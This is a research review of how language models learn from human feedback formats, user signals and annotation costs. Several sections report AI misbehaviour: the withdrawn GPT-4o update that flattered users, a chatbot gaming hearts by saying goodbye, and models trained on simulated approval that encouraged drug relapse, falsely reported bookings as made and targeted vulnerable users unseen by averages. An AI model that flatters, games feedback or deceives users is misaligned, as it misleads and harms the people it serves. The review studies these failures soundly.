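Writers may also take shortcuts, though the evidence for this is indirect. Participants in the email study could start from a GPT-4 draft, and on average they changed a little under half of it. They may have liked the rest or not bothered to change it, but a model trained on the result learns to imitate the unchanged text either way. In the InstructGPT data, the median demonstration was 18 tokens long for prompts that annotators wrote themselves and 39 for customers' prompts. Annotators writing their own prompts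 can choose ones that are quick to answer, although the two groups of prompts may also have involved different kinds of task.

Most paid writers also have to imagine their readers, as OpenAI's annotators did. OpenAI at first asked the annotators whether answers were potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answers.

Writing for a judge can differ from writing for a reader. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to write ideal summaries of Reddit posts. Human judges preferred these to the posters' own summaries 72% of the time. The annotators may have been better writers, but they also knew the study's criteria and wrote longer summaries, averaging 41 tokens compared with 32.5. The posters were writing for other Reddit users, and the study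 did not measure which summaries those users preferred.

### Learning from critiques of summaries

The same study provides the most careful test of critiques against other formats. For each of 5,000 posts, one annotator picked the better of two model-written summaries, wrote a critique of a third that had to address its most important fault, and wrote an ideal summary. FeedME, an OpenAI model, wrote five revisions based on the critique, then chose the one that followed it best. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3 on the chosen revisions and other copies on either the annotators' summaries or the unrevised ones.

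| Model | Wins against human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained on revisions based on critiques | 31.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
| FeedME without further training | 22.5% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the lead of critiques over demonstrations could easily be due to chance. The unrevised summaries in the third row are a useful baseline because they contained no new human feedback. Critiques added 4 points to that baseline, while 5,000 human-written summaries added less than 2.

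The human summaries were generally better than the revisions, but they seem to have been harder for GPT-3 to imitate. In a test with 1,000 examples, GPT-3 learned to predict the revisions more accurately than the human summaries. A developer may therefore make better use of a person's idea by having a model put it into words.

Scheurer and colleagues used the comparisons differently, training a reward model on them and having it choose the best of 64 FeedME summaries for each post. This did better than any method in the table. In a separate evaluation, the reward model chose among 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions, and its choices beat human-written summaries 50.8% of the time. The two formats seem to teach different things. But the methods that used comparisons had 64 attempts at each summary and the others had one, so the study doesn't show that comparisons are the better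 format.

The critiques explain only part of the improvement in the revisions. When FeedME revised a summary without a critique, judges preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time. This rose to 63.9% with a critique, and to 69.1% when FeedME also picked the best of its five revisions. Before this selection, only half of the revisions written with a critique fixed the fault described in the critique, compared with 31% of those written without seeing it.

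The usefulness of a critique is therefore limited by how well a model can interpret it. The researchers also asked GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest model did this exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.2%. Current models follow instructions far better, so critiques are probably more useful now than these results suggest.

The critic's skill matters too. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the researchers wrote 100 critiques themselves and often spelled out what the revision should include. The model trained on the revisions did better than FeedME. When they repeated the experiment with 100 critiques from paid annotators, the model did worse.

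### Models as critics

More recent systems train an artificial critic on people's critiques, or use no human critiques at all. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected critiques and edits from annotators paid by the chip company NVIDIA, and used them to train one model to criticise answers and another to edit them. When a user asks a question, a third model drafts an answer and these two criticise and edit it, without further human feedback. Scores on Arena Hard, a benchmark of answers to open-ended requests, rose when the system produced more drafts, critiques and edits. The result shows that such a system can make good use of extra computing, but not whether critiques and edits teach more than comparisons would have done.

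In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed the method of turning a critique into marks on parts of an answer. In their main experiments, GPT-4o explained what was good or bad about an answer and then marked the relevant phrases. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, learned to produce similar critiques and marks, and the marks became rewards for the assistant.

They tested this on the Reddit posts that Scheurer's team had used, and started every method from the same Llama model. The scores in the table, which range from 0 to 1, measure how closely a summary's wording matches that of a human-written one.

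| Training | Match with human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| Imitating human-written summaries | 0.195 |
| Learning directly from preferred and rejected summaries | 0.224 |
| Imitating revisions based on critiques | 0.259 |
| Reinforcement learning with one score per summary | 0.262 |
| Marks based on human critiques | 0.286 |
| Marks based on GPT-4o's critiques | 0.291 |

Human critiques did almost as well as GPT-4o's, and the difference is too small to say which critic was better. Word overlap with a human-written summary is also a crude measure, because a summary can score well and still leave out what a reader needs.

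Programming offers a firmer test because a program either passes its checks or fails them. The model trained on marks solved 66.1% of problems on average, while a model trained on a single score per program solved 62.5%. When GPT-4o marked the phrases without first explaining its reasoning, the average fell to 59.2%. Marks seem to have worked better than a single score only when GPT-4o first explained what was wrong.

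The method has more trouble with omissions. In one of the paper's examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, but the phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which are not the problem. This could be a serious weakness for summaries, where most complaints are about coverage. The smaller model also found only 43% of the summary tokens that its teacher, GPT-4o, had marked as poor.

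### How critiques mislead

In Scheurer and colleagues' data, 77% of critiques were about coverage, 16% about accuracy and 5% about coherence. Many of the complaints about coverage were probably fair, because the summaries used only 29 of the 48 tokens allowed. But a missing fact is also one of the easiest faults to name. Someone who finds a sentence dull or slightly condescending may not be able to say why, and may complain about something else. The annotators reported that 92% of their critiques covered every important fault, but they were judging their own work.

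Complaints about coverage also favour longer answers. When judges compared the five revisions of a summary, the longest beat a randomly chosen one 65% of the time, while the revision FeedME picked as best following the critique did so only 56% of the time. A developer who trains on revisions may therefore believe that the assistant is learning to include important facts when it is partly learning to write more.

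The reason a person gives may also differ from what influenced her. In the PRISM data, people's reasons for choosing an answer had little to do with any feature researchers could measure in the text. If the tenant says the first sentence adds nothing when its cheerful tone annoys her, the assistant will cut the sentence and keep the tone. Scheurer's team could not check whether annotators' critiques matched their choices, because each annotator critiqued a summary that was not one of the two they had compared.

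A model may also apply a remark too widely. The tenant doesn't need the reason for the roof repairs because she has seen the leak. But if her assistant learns to leave out all reasons, it will also omit the ones she needs when the landlord writes to raise the rent. Researchers call this overgeneralisation, and in *RLVF* (2024) Moritz Stephan and colleagues proposed a way to learn from verbal feedback without it. A developer can reduce the risk by asking the tenant when her remark applies, and by including letters in the training data that the assistant should handle as before.

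Models can overgeneralise from demonstrations too. After learning a person's writing style with DITTO, some models refused to write programs, and one replied, "I have no idea how to write code." The researchers solved this by using the personalised version only for relevant requests. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, cite a worse case, in which a model that had learned to write insecure code began behaving maliciously in unrelated conversations.

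### Correcting what choices taught

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose showing people what a model has inferred from their choices and letting them correct any errors. This tests whether people's statements can fix the mistakes a model makes when it learns from choices. It also requires less effort from people than writing an instruction from scratch.

For each subject, such as films, an AI model lists reasons why someone might choose one option over another, and condenses these into ten qualities, such as emotional depth, humour and action. The researchers then work out how strongly each option has each quality. A person's preferences become ten weights, θ, which the system chooses by minimising

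Penalty for mispredicted choices + (λ/2)|θ|² + (μ/2)|θ − θ*|²

The second term keeps the weights small. In the third, θ* stands for the weights that her corrections imply, and μ sets how much the system relies on them. If μ is 0, her corrections have no effect.

About 450 people each made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas, and another 449 each made 20 choices between films. A third of each group saw no inferences. For these people, a model using the ten named qualities predicted their other choices better than one using ten random combinations of features, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

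The rest saw three inferences after each choice, for example, that they loved emotional films. Some could keep or remove each inference, and others could change its strength on a five-step scale. The table shows how many percentage points their corrections added to the accuracy of a model that used only their choices and the named qualities.

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
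| Keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change the strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Corrections helped in three of the four cases, and the 0.7-point fall in the fourth could be chance. With the experiment's settings, they helped less as the model saw more choices. This fits the idea that words are most useful when there are few choices and many possible explanations for them.

In all four cases, participants preferred the profile that included their corrections, even for films with the keep-or-remove option, where accuracy did not improve. They may have liked the profile because they had helped write it, or it may have captured something that 20 choices could not test. The two results also concern different versions of the model, since participants judged profiles that relied more heavily on their corrections than the researchers later found best for accuracy.

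The experiment doesn't show that corrections are a better use of people's time than more choices, because no group made extra choices in the time others spent considering up to 60 inferences. Participants also didn't have to watch the films they picked, so the experiment compared two kinds of stated preference.

### Unequal comparisons between formats

A fair comparison would give each format the same starting model and the same amount of annotator time. Many studies instead use the same number of examples, which favours formats that take longer per example.

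| Formats compared | Same number of examples? | Same annotation time? | Same starting model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: demonstrations alone, or with comparisons added | No | No | Yes |
| DITTO: 4 demonstrations or 500 comparisons | No | Not reported | Yes |
| Reddit summaries: critiques or demonstrations | Yes | Nearly | Yes |
| Reddit summaries: critiques or comparisons | Yes | No | No |
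| Films and dilemmas: choices alone, or with corrections added | Same choices, plus corrections | No | Yes |

The fairest of these comparisons is between critiques and demonstrations for summarizing Reddit posts. Annotators took 182.5 seconds on average to write a critique and 195.5 to write an ideal summary. With almost equal annotation time and the same model to train, the two formats gave results too close to distinguish. The critiques still had some advantage, because FeedME, which had already been trained on human feedback, wrote the revisions.

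Each comparison took annotators 61.5 seconds, so they could have made nearly 15,000 comparisons in the time they spent writing 5,000 critiques. Scheurer and colleagues trained the reward model on only 5,000 comparisons. Using it still led to better summaries than using the critiques, but it had the advantage of choosing from 64 attempts. *Text2Grad* started every method from the same model, but its critiques came mostly from GPT-4o, so its results don't show how human annotators should spend their time.

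None of these studies fairly tests comparisons against critiques or demonstrations. A fair test would have the same people spend equal hours on each format, train copies of one model on the results with similar amounts of computing, and have those people use the trained models for their own tasks.

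## What the behaviour of real users shows

People who use a released assistant bring their own tasks and are affected by the results, so what they do next is the closest thing this field has to revealed preference. Their behaviour may still not meet economists' conditions for inferring preferences from choices, such as that people have experience with the decision and choose actively.

Ordinary use leaves several kinds of evidence. If the tenant forwards her summary unchanged, adds the deadline or returns next week with another letter, she is acting for her own purposes, and the developer learns something as a by-product. A click is weaker evidence because she opens something before she knows what is in it. A thumbs up or down only states a preference, and few people give one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot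 put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages.

Complaints typed into the chat are more common. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. About 17% contained negative feedback, such as pointing out an error, and 82% expressed no opinion, leaving about 1% for praise. Typed feedback thus comes mostly from annoyed users, while hearts come from a few pleased ones. Neither covers people who leave without responding, like the tenant who closed the window.

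Some real users have little at stake. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) contrasts WildChat, where people used a free chatbot for daily tasks, with conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people came to compare models. Someone who asks a trick question to see which model fails doesn't need the answer, so her choice between models is closer to an annotator's.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

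On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing it because the model had started to flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused "too much on short-term feedback", and it gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

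OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 8. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest answer. If thumbs ratings get 30% of the weight, the honest answer scores 7.1 and the flattering one 7.3, so training favours the flattering answer even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

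The update looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in a small user trial that tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI's release checks did not test for. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

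Afterwards OpenAI said it would add such a test, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback, and promised in its first account to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

The case is good evidence that a short trial of user approval can miss a serious fault, even when it measures users' behaviour as well as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the fault, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison with a model trained without the ratings. OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend before it reversed the update, so users may have helped to expose the problem as well as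 create it.

### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that the GPT-4o case lacks. They trained a reward model on a million of the Meta chatbot's messages to predict which ones users would give a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on predicted hearts, and randomly assigned each user to one version.

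| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column shows a side effect. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model with the highest weight learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, sometimes in every message. Both models trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

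The 28% gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats a million messages as independent even though one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

Neither figure shows that most users were happier. Suppose the original and new models each send 100,000 messages, and users give the original model's messages 100 hearts. A tenth of the new model's messages go to people who want companionship. They are delighted with it and give hearts to 1% of their messages, or 100 hearts. Everyone else likes the new tone less and gives hearts to only 0.03%, or 27. The total rises by 27%, although nine-tenths of the messages went to people who preferred the old model. The real pattern may be less extreme, but the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

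Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. New users whose share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. People who already like a chatbot probably both give more hearts and stay longer, so this doesn't show that training a model to earn hearts will make users stay. The live test counted hearts, and the researchers left training for retention to future work.

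### Flattery and satisfaction

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their actions or did not. People with the endorsing AI rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, but a developer who saw only the ratings would record an improvement.

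The preferences people state differ from those their behaviour shows. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. In the paper's own study, 398 participants each used one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. One version had no special instructions, one put accuracy first, and the other two flattered the user, one mildly and one strongly.

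In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most flattering version 9%. Participants nevertheless found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They hadn't seen the test results, and in the email study the version they used made no detectable difference to the quality of their final drafts. They may have rejected its cooler manner without noticing any gain in accuracy.

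The more flattering model did not earn higher ratings than the ordinary one, though with about 50 people per version in each study, a small gain could have gone undetected. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) gives stronger evidence that users' liking for flattery has a limit. Ratings rose as answers went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when they became sycophantic. Users may therefore mark down heavy flattery but favour a milder kind. Mild flattery is also harder to notice, and Naveed and Fain's ordinary model already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark.

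People still tend to prefer an agreeable AI when they can compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and picked the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic AI was picked 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

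### Training on simulated approval

Testing how far a model would go to please real users would require training it repeatedly on their approval and letting it do harm. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users instead. Language models played the users and rated each conversation, and the researchers trained a small Llama model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations over successive rounds.

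The experiments covered four settings. In the first, a user confided a wish to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and liked answers that supported it, so the model learned to encourage her. In the second, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that failed. The user could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky, and the model learned to play down the dangers. In the fourth, it learned to agree with extreme political views.

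Williams and colleagues set up the simulated users to approve of these answers, and they acknowledge that the setting with risky advice was unrealistic. The experiment shows how training on such feedback affects a model, but it doesn't measure how many real users would give that feedback.

However, even a small number of such users may be enough. In the first setting, the researchers made only 2% of users easy to win over with harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change, so a developer looking at averages would have missed the problem.

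The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the first setting, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another AI judged harmful worked better. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

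### Posts that people engage with and posts they want

Thumbs and hearts are stated preferences, so these results might seem to favour learning from what people do. Social media companies have done this for years. In 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting, among other things, whether a user would reply to them, share them or linger on them. In its own tests, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking than with posts in date order.

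In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 American Twitter users whether they wanted the posts that the platform's ranking chose for them. A browser extension collected the first ten posts Twitter would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

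Users rated the posts that Twitter chose slightly higher overall than the most recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political posts it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political posts also expressed much more anger, and Twitter's choices in general showed more hostility to the other political side.

Users choose whom to follow, so a large number of angry posts on Twitter might only mean that they follow angry people. The comparison with recent posts is important because it shows that the algorithm added anger beyond what resulted from that choice.

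Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly 20 posts by each person's answers and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, mainly because they included fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want can therefore also favour content they agree with.

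This side effect may depend on the small pool of posts, half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected. A larger pool might have included polite posts from the other side. When the researchers used hostility only to break ties between posts that a reader had rated equally, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more posts from their own side.

The survey can't show whether people's clicks or their answers better reflect what they want. Someone may say she doesn't want to see an angry post because she regrets reading such posts, or only because that answer sounds better, since what she said didn't affect her feed.

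### Reading more and getting less from it

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a company that only wants to please its users could still misjudge what they want by watching what they do. It compares the company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

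In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and what she really wants is what the reflective side wants. Each item she reads is worth v to her on average while she is still interested. It also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she remains interested with probability q. But with probability p, an item appeals to her impulsive side, and she goes on to the next one without deciding to. On average,

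Items read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the time when she is interested. The second covers the items she reads afterwards because she can't stop, each of which gives her nothing and leaves her worse off by W. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | p | q | Items read | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
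| Harder to stop reading | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to stop reading | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 9 |

A company that counts items read can't distinguish the last two rows. She would still read nine items if the hard-to-stop content were worth 1.9 an item to her instead of 2, but her net value would be only 0.5. In the original example, the company sees engagement climb steadily as p rises, until p passes 5/6 and she stops visiting because her net value would be negative.

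Her reflective side decides whether to visit, so a return visit is better evidence than a long session. Her return shows that she expects to gain something, but not how much, since she returns in all four rows, whether she gains 1 or 9.

The length of a conversation with an assistant is also ambiguous. A tenant who sends four messages about her landlord's letter may be curious about her rights, or she may still be trying to find out the deadline. Meta's model that said goodbye too often would have looked efficient to a developer who wanted short conversations.

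### Code that programmers accept and keep

Behaviour is most useful where people act on an output at once and can soon tell whether it works. Code editors suggest the next few lines as a programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept them. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the editor Cursor learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. The system handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers can release a new version and collect data for the next within two hours.

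Their simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of success. The model also learns from this reward when to produce nothing, whereas most feedback formats evaluate an output that already exists.

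The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. This is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was better.

Acceptance rate can mislead when it is the only target. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub reports that it first trained its Copilot assistant to maximise acceptance rate, and found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters remain in the code later. A programmer may press Tab out of habit or to get a closer look, but is less likely to keep code that doesn't work.

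A newer Copilot model raised the number of accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version had learned to write longer suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub penalised such suggestions. Cursor reports smaller gains from training Composer, its coding agent, on real use. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Both companies' new models were also faster, which may explain part of the gains.

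Users can usually tell when a program fails, but errors in most writing are harder to notice. For example, a tenant who keeps a summary with the wrong date may not notice the mistake until the date has passed.

### Learning from edits

A developer can learn from a user's edit in three ways. When the tenant adds the deadline and deletes the first sentence, the developer can treat her final version as a demonstration, treat it as the winner of a comparison with the draft, or use the amount she changed as a score for the draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses all three uses and finds that none is always best. Combining them worked best in the two domains it tested.

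The draft also influences the edit. In an example from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), a simulated user wants an article about hot dogs summarized in a style for young children. The assistant's first draft is in a question-and-answer format. The user rewrites it for children but keeps that format, although nothing in the user's preferences asks for it. A developer who used the edited version as a demonstration would teach the assistant to repeat its mistake.

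Real users may also leave parts of a draft unchanged to save effort. A developer could check how much the draft affects what users write by occasionally asking them to write a short text from scratch and comparing it with their edits.

### Users who choose between two answers

When OpenAI asks ChatGPT users which of two answers is better, they lose almost nothing by choosing carelessly. A company can test its annotators with questions that have known answers, but it can't easily test users this way because they write their own questions.

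Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from models of different ability. If careful users would choose the stronger model's answer a share μ of the time, then a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

An attentiveness (η) of 1 means a user always chooses carefully, and 0 means she always picks at random. If μ is 0.9, a user who picks the stronger model's answer 70% of the time has an η of 0.5, so the developer can infer that about half her choices are careful. With many users, an algorithm can estimate how attentiveness varies and remove the least attentive.

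Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model made their careful choices, and their careless ones were random. Keeping only the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original in all four main tests, by between 1 and 6 percentage points, despite the loss of data. When both answers in a choice came from the same model, the method could not identify careless users and did not help.

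The simulation supports the statistics but is weak evidence about real users, whose tastes differ. If the stronger model writes longer answers and the tenant likes short ones, she will often choose the weaker model's answer, and the method will class her as careless. When μ varies between people, Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their questions into account. This would help if people with similar tastes also ask similar questions.

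The filter also doesn't remove mistakes that most people share. If the stronger model flatters users and most people like the flattery, someone who attentively picks the flattering answer every time will look like an excellent judge.

### Looking further ahead

Developers can respond to these problems by waiting longer before they judge an answer. GitHub waits a short time to count the code that users retain, while OpenAI has promised to weight long-term satisfaction, which would require a longer wait. Waiting reduces the influence of habits and first impressions and gives users time to discover mistakes.

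The best test over a longer period is the main study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 1,364 people were asked either to discuss personal problems with an assigned AI every other day for three weeks or, as a control group, to use none. Users of the sycophantic AI kept finding it more helpful than users of the neutral AI found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood. A developer who asked for ratings only after three weeks would still have preferred the sycophantic model.

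Users of the sycophantic AI reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, rating it at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so the result needs replicating. But it suggests that a delayed survey should ask users how things turned out as well as what they think of the assistant.

Longer periods also give a system more time to influence the person who will judge it. In the risky-advice setting of Williams and colleagues, users who took the risk enjoyed it and gave more positive feedback later in the conversation, so the model learned to push them towards it. The researchers found no significant increase in harm when they trained over as many as ten steps, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

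Modelling people's errors can help when the developer knows what kind of error to expect. Cai and Li's method works for random clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues show how a company could use a little extra data to learn which content people consume against their wishes. In both cases the developer needs evidence from outside the behaviour, such as expert judgements of the two models' answers or a survey of what users valued.

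Delayed questions have their own selection problem, because people who have stopped using an assistant are the hardest to reach and may have the most to say about it. A developer can reduce the problem by choosing users at random on the day they ask for help and following up with those who don't reply, instead of waiting for volunteers. The tenant might have given the summary a thumbs up on the day she read it, but she would be worth contacting after 14 March, when she knows whether she objected in time.

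## Time, effort and money for each format

A developer would learn more from following up with the tenant in March than from her thumbs up, but it would also take more of the tenant's time. Every format except implicit feedback takes effort from somebody. Many researchers have assumed that comparisons are easy because they only require a click, and that demonstrations are hard because they require the most input.

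### How demanding each format is

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) tested this assumption with 144 online workers. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on captioning photographs. Each worker used four formats, in varying orders, and answered five questions in each.

| Format | Spacecraft task | Caption task | Preference rank (spacecraft, captions) |
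|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Fly the craft with the keyboard | Type a one-word caption | 1st, 3rd |
| Thumb up or down | Judge a clip of a landing | Judge a caption | 3rd, 1st |
| Comparison | Pick the better of two clips | Pick the better of two captions | 2nd, 2nd |
| Marking the good part | Select the best stretch of a clip | Select the parts of the photograph that best justify a caption | 4th, 4th |

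Marking the good part, a simple kind of critique, took people longest in both tasks. They also rated it the most mentally demanding and frustrating format, and the hardest to use. Thumbs and demonstrations were generally the least demanding. In the spacecraft task, comparisons took longer than thumbs or demonstrations, probably because people had to watch two clips. People were also less confident in their comparisons. In the caption task, they were most confident in the captions they typed.

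While they worked, participants had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slow reactions suggest a heavy mental load. In the caption task, people reacted fastest while marking photographs, although they said this format was the hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people had more opportunity to watch the circle because marking took longer.

The study is good evidence that comparisons are not always easiest, but its tasks were very simple. Summarizing a four-page letter takes much more thought than typing "library" under a photograph. Koppol and colleagues measured how people experienced each format, but not whether their answers would train a good model. A person may find demonstrations easy because she types the first word that occurs to her.

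Demonstrations take more physical effort than comparisons when people have to move a real robot arm. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) gave a standard workload questionnaire to 12 people who had chosen between robot movements, and compared their answers with those of 12 people from an earlier study who had guided an arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the physical part, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. The groups were too small to show whether comparisons also took less mental effort. The physical advantage doesn't apply to text, because writing a summary takes little physical effort.

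### What an hour of annotation buys

The table converts the average annotation times from Scheurer and colleagues' study of Reddit summaries into costs at $20 an hour, the rate Ghosal and colleagues paid their participants.

| Format | Average time | Answers per hour | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 61.5 seconds | 59 | $0.34 |
| Critique | 182.5 seconds | 20 | $1.01 |
| Written summary | 195.5 seconds | 18 | $1.09 |

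The actual cost would be higher, because a developer also has to recruit, train and check annotators. Turning critiques into revisions also takes some computing. But a developer may save money on comparisons by hiring people who can recognise a good summary but not write one.

The times also depend on whether the annotator has already read the material. As Fageot and colleagues point out, most of the work of judging a long text or video is reading or watching it, so a second question about the same material adds little work. A critique collected alone might therefore take longer than it did in the Reddit study, where the annotator read each post once for all three kinds of feedback.

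A developer can also pay several annotators to judge the same pair. In OpenAI's summarisation project, this raised agreement with the researchers from 72% for one annotator to 77% for the majority of three. If the researchers' pick counts as correct and each summary is equally likely to be better, one annotator's pick provides 0.14 bits of information about which summary is better, and the majority pick provides 0.22. For the same money as the majority pick, three annotators judging three different pairs would provide 0.43 bits in total. This supports OpenAI's decision to collect one judgement for most pairs, though a developer needs some repeated judgements to find out how reliable the annotators are.

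### Information per minute

A developer with a fixed budget can rank possible requests by

Value of a request = chance of an answer × expected information gain / cost

The earlier example with four equally likely goals shows how this changes the choice of format. A user either demonstrates by picking from 100 options, 96 of which are useless, or compares two of the four good ones. Suppose she always answers, and takes 195.5 seconds for a demonstration and 61.5 seconds for a comparison, as in the Reddit study.

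| β | Chance that the demonstration is right | Bits per minute from demonstrations | Bits per minute from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 25% | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 80% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.61 | 0.49 |

At β = 3.5, one demonstration and one comparison provide the same amount of information, but the developer can collect three comparisons in the time one demonstration takes. Demonstrations are a better use of time only when β is above about 6, which means the person giving feedback must get at least 80% of them right. A developer who wrongly assumes a β of 10 for someone whose β is 3.5 will ask for demonstrations and learn less than a third as much per minute as from comparisons.

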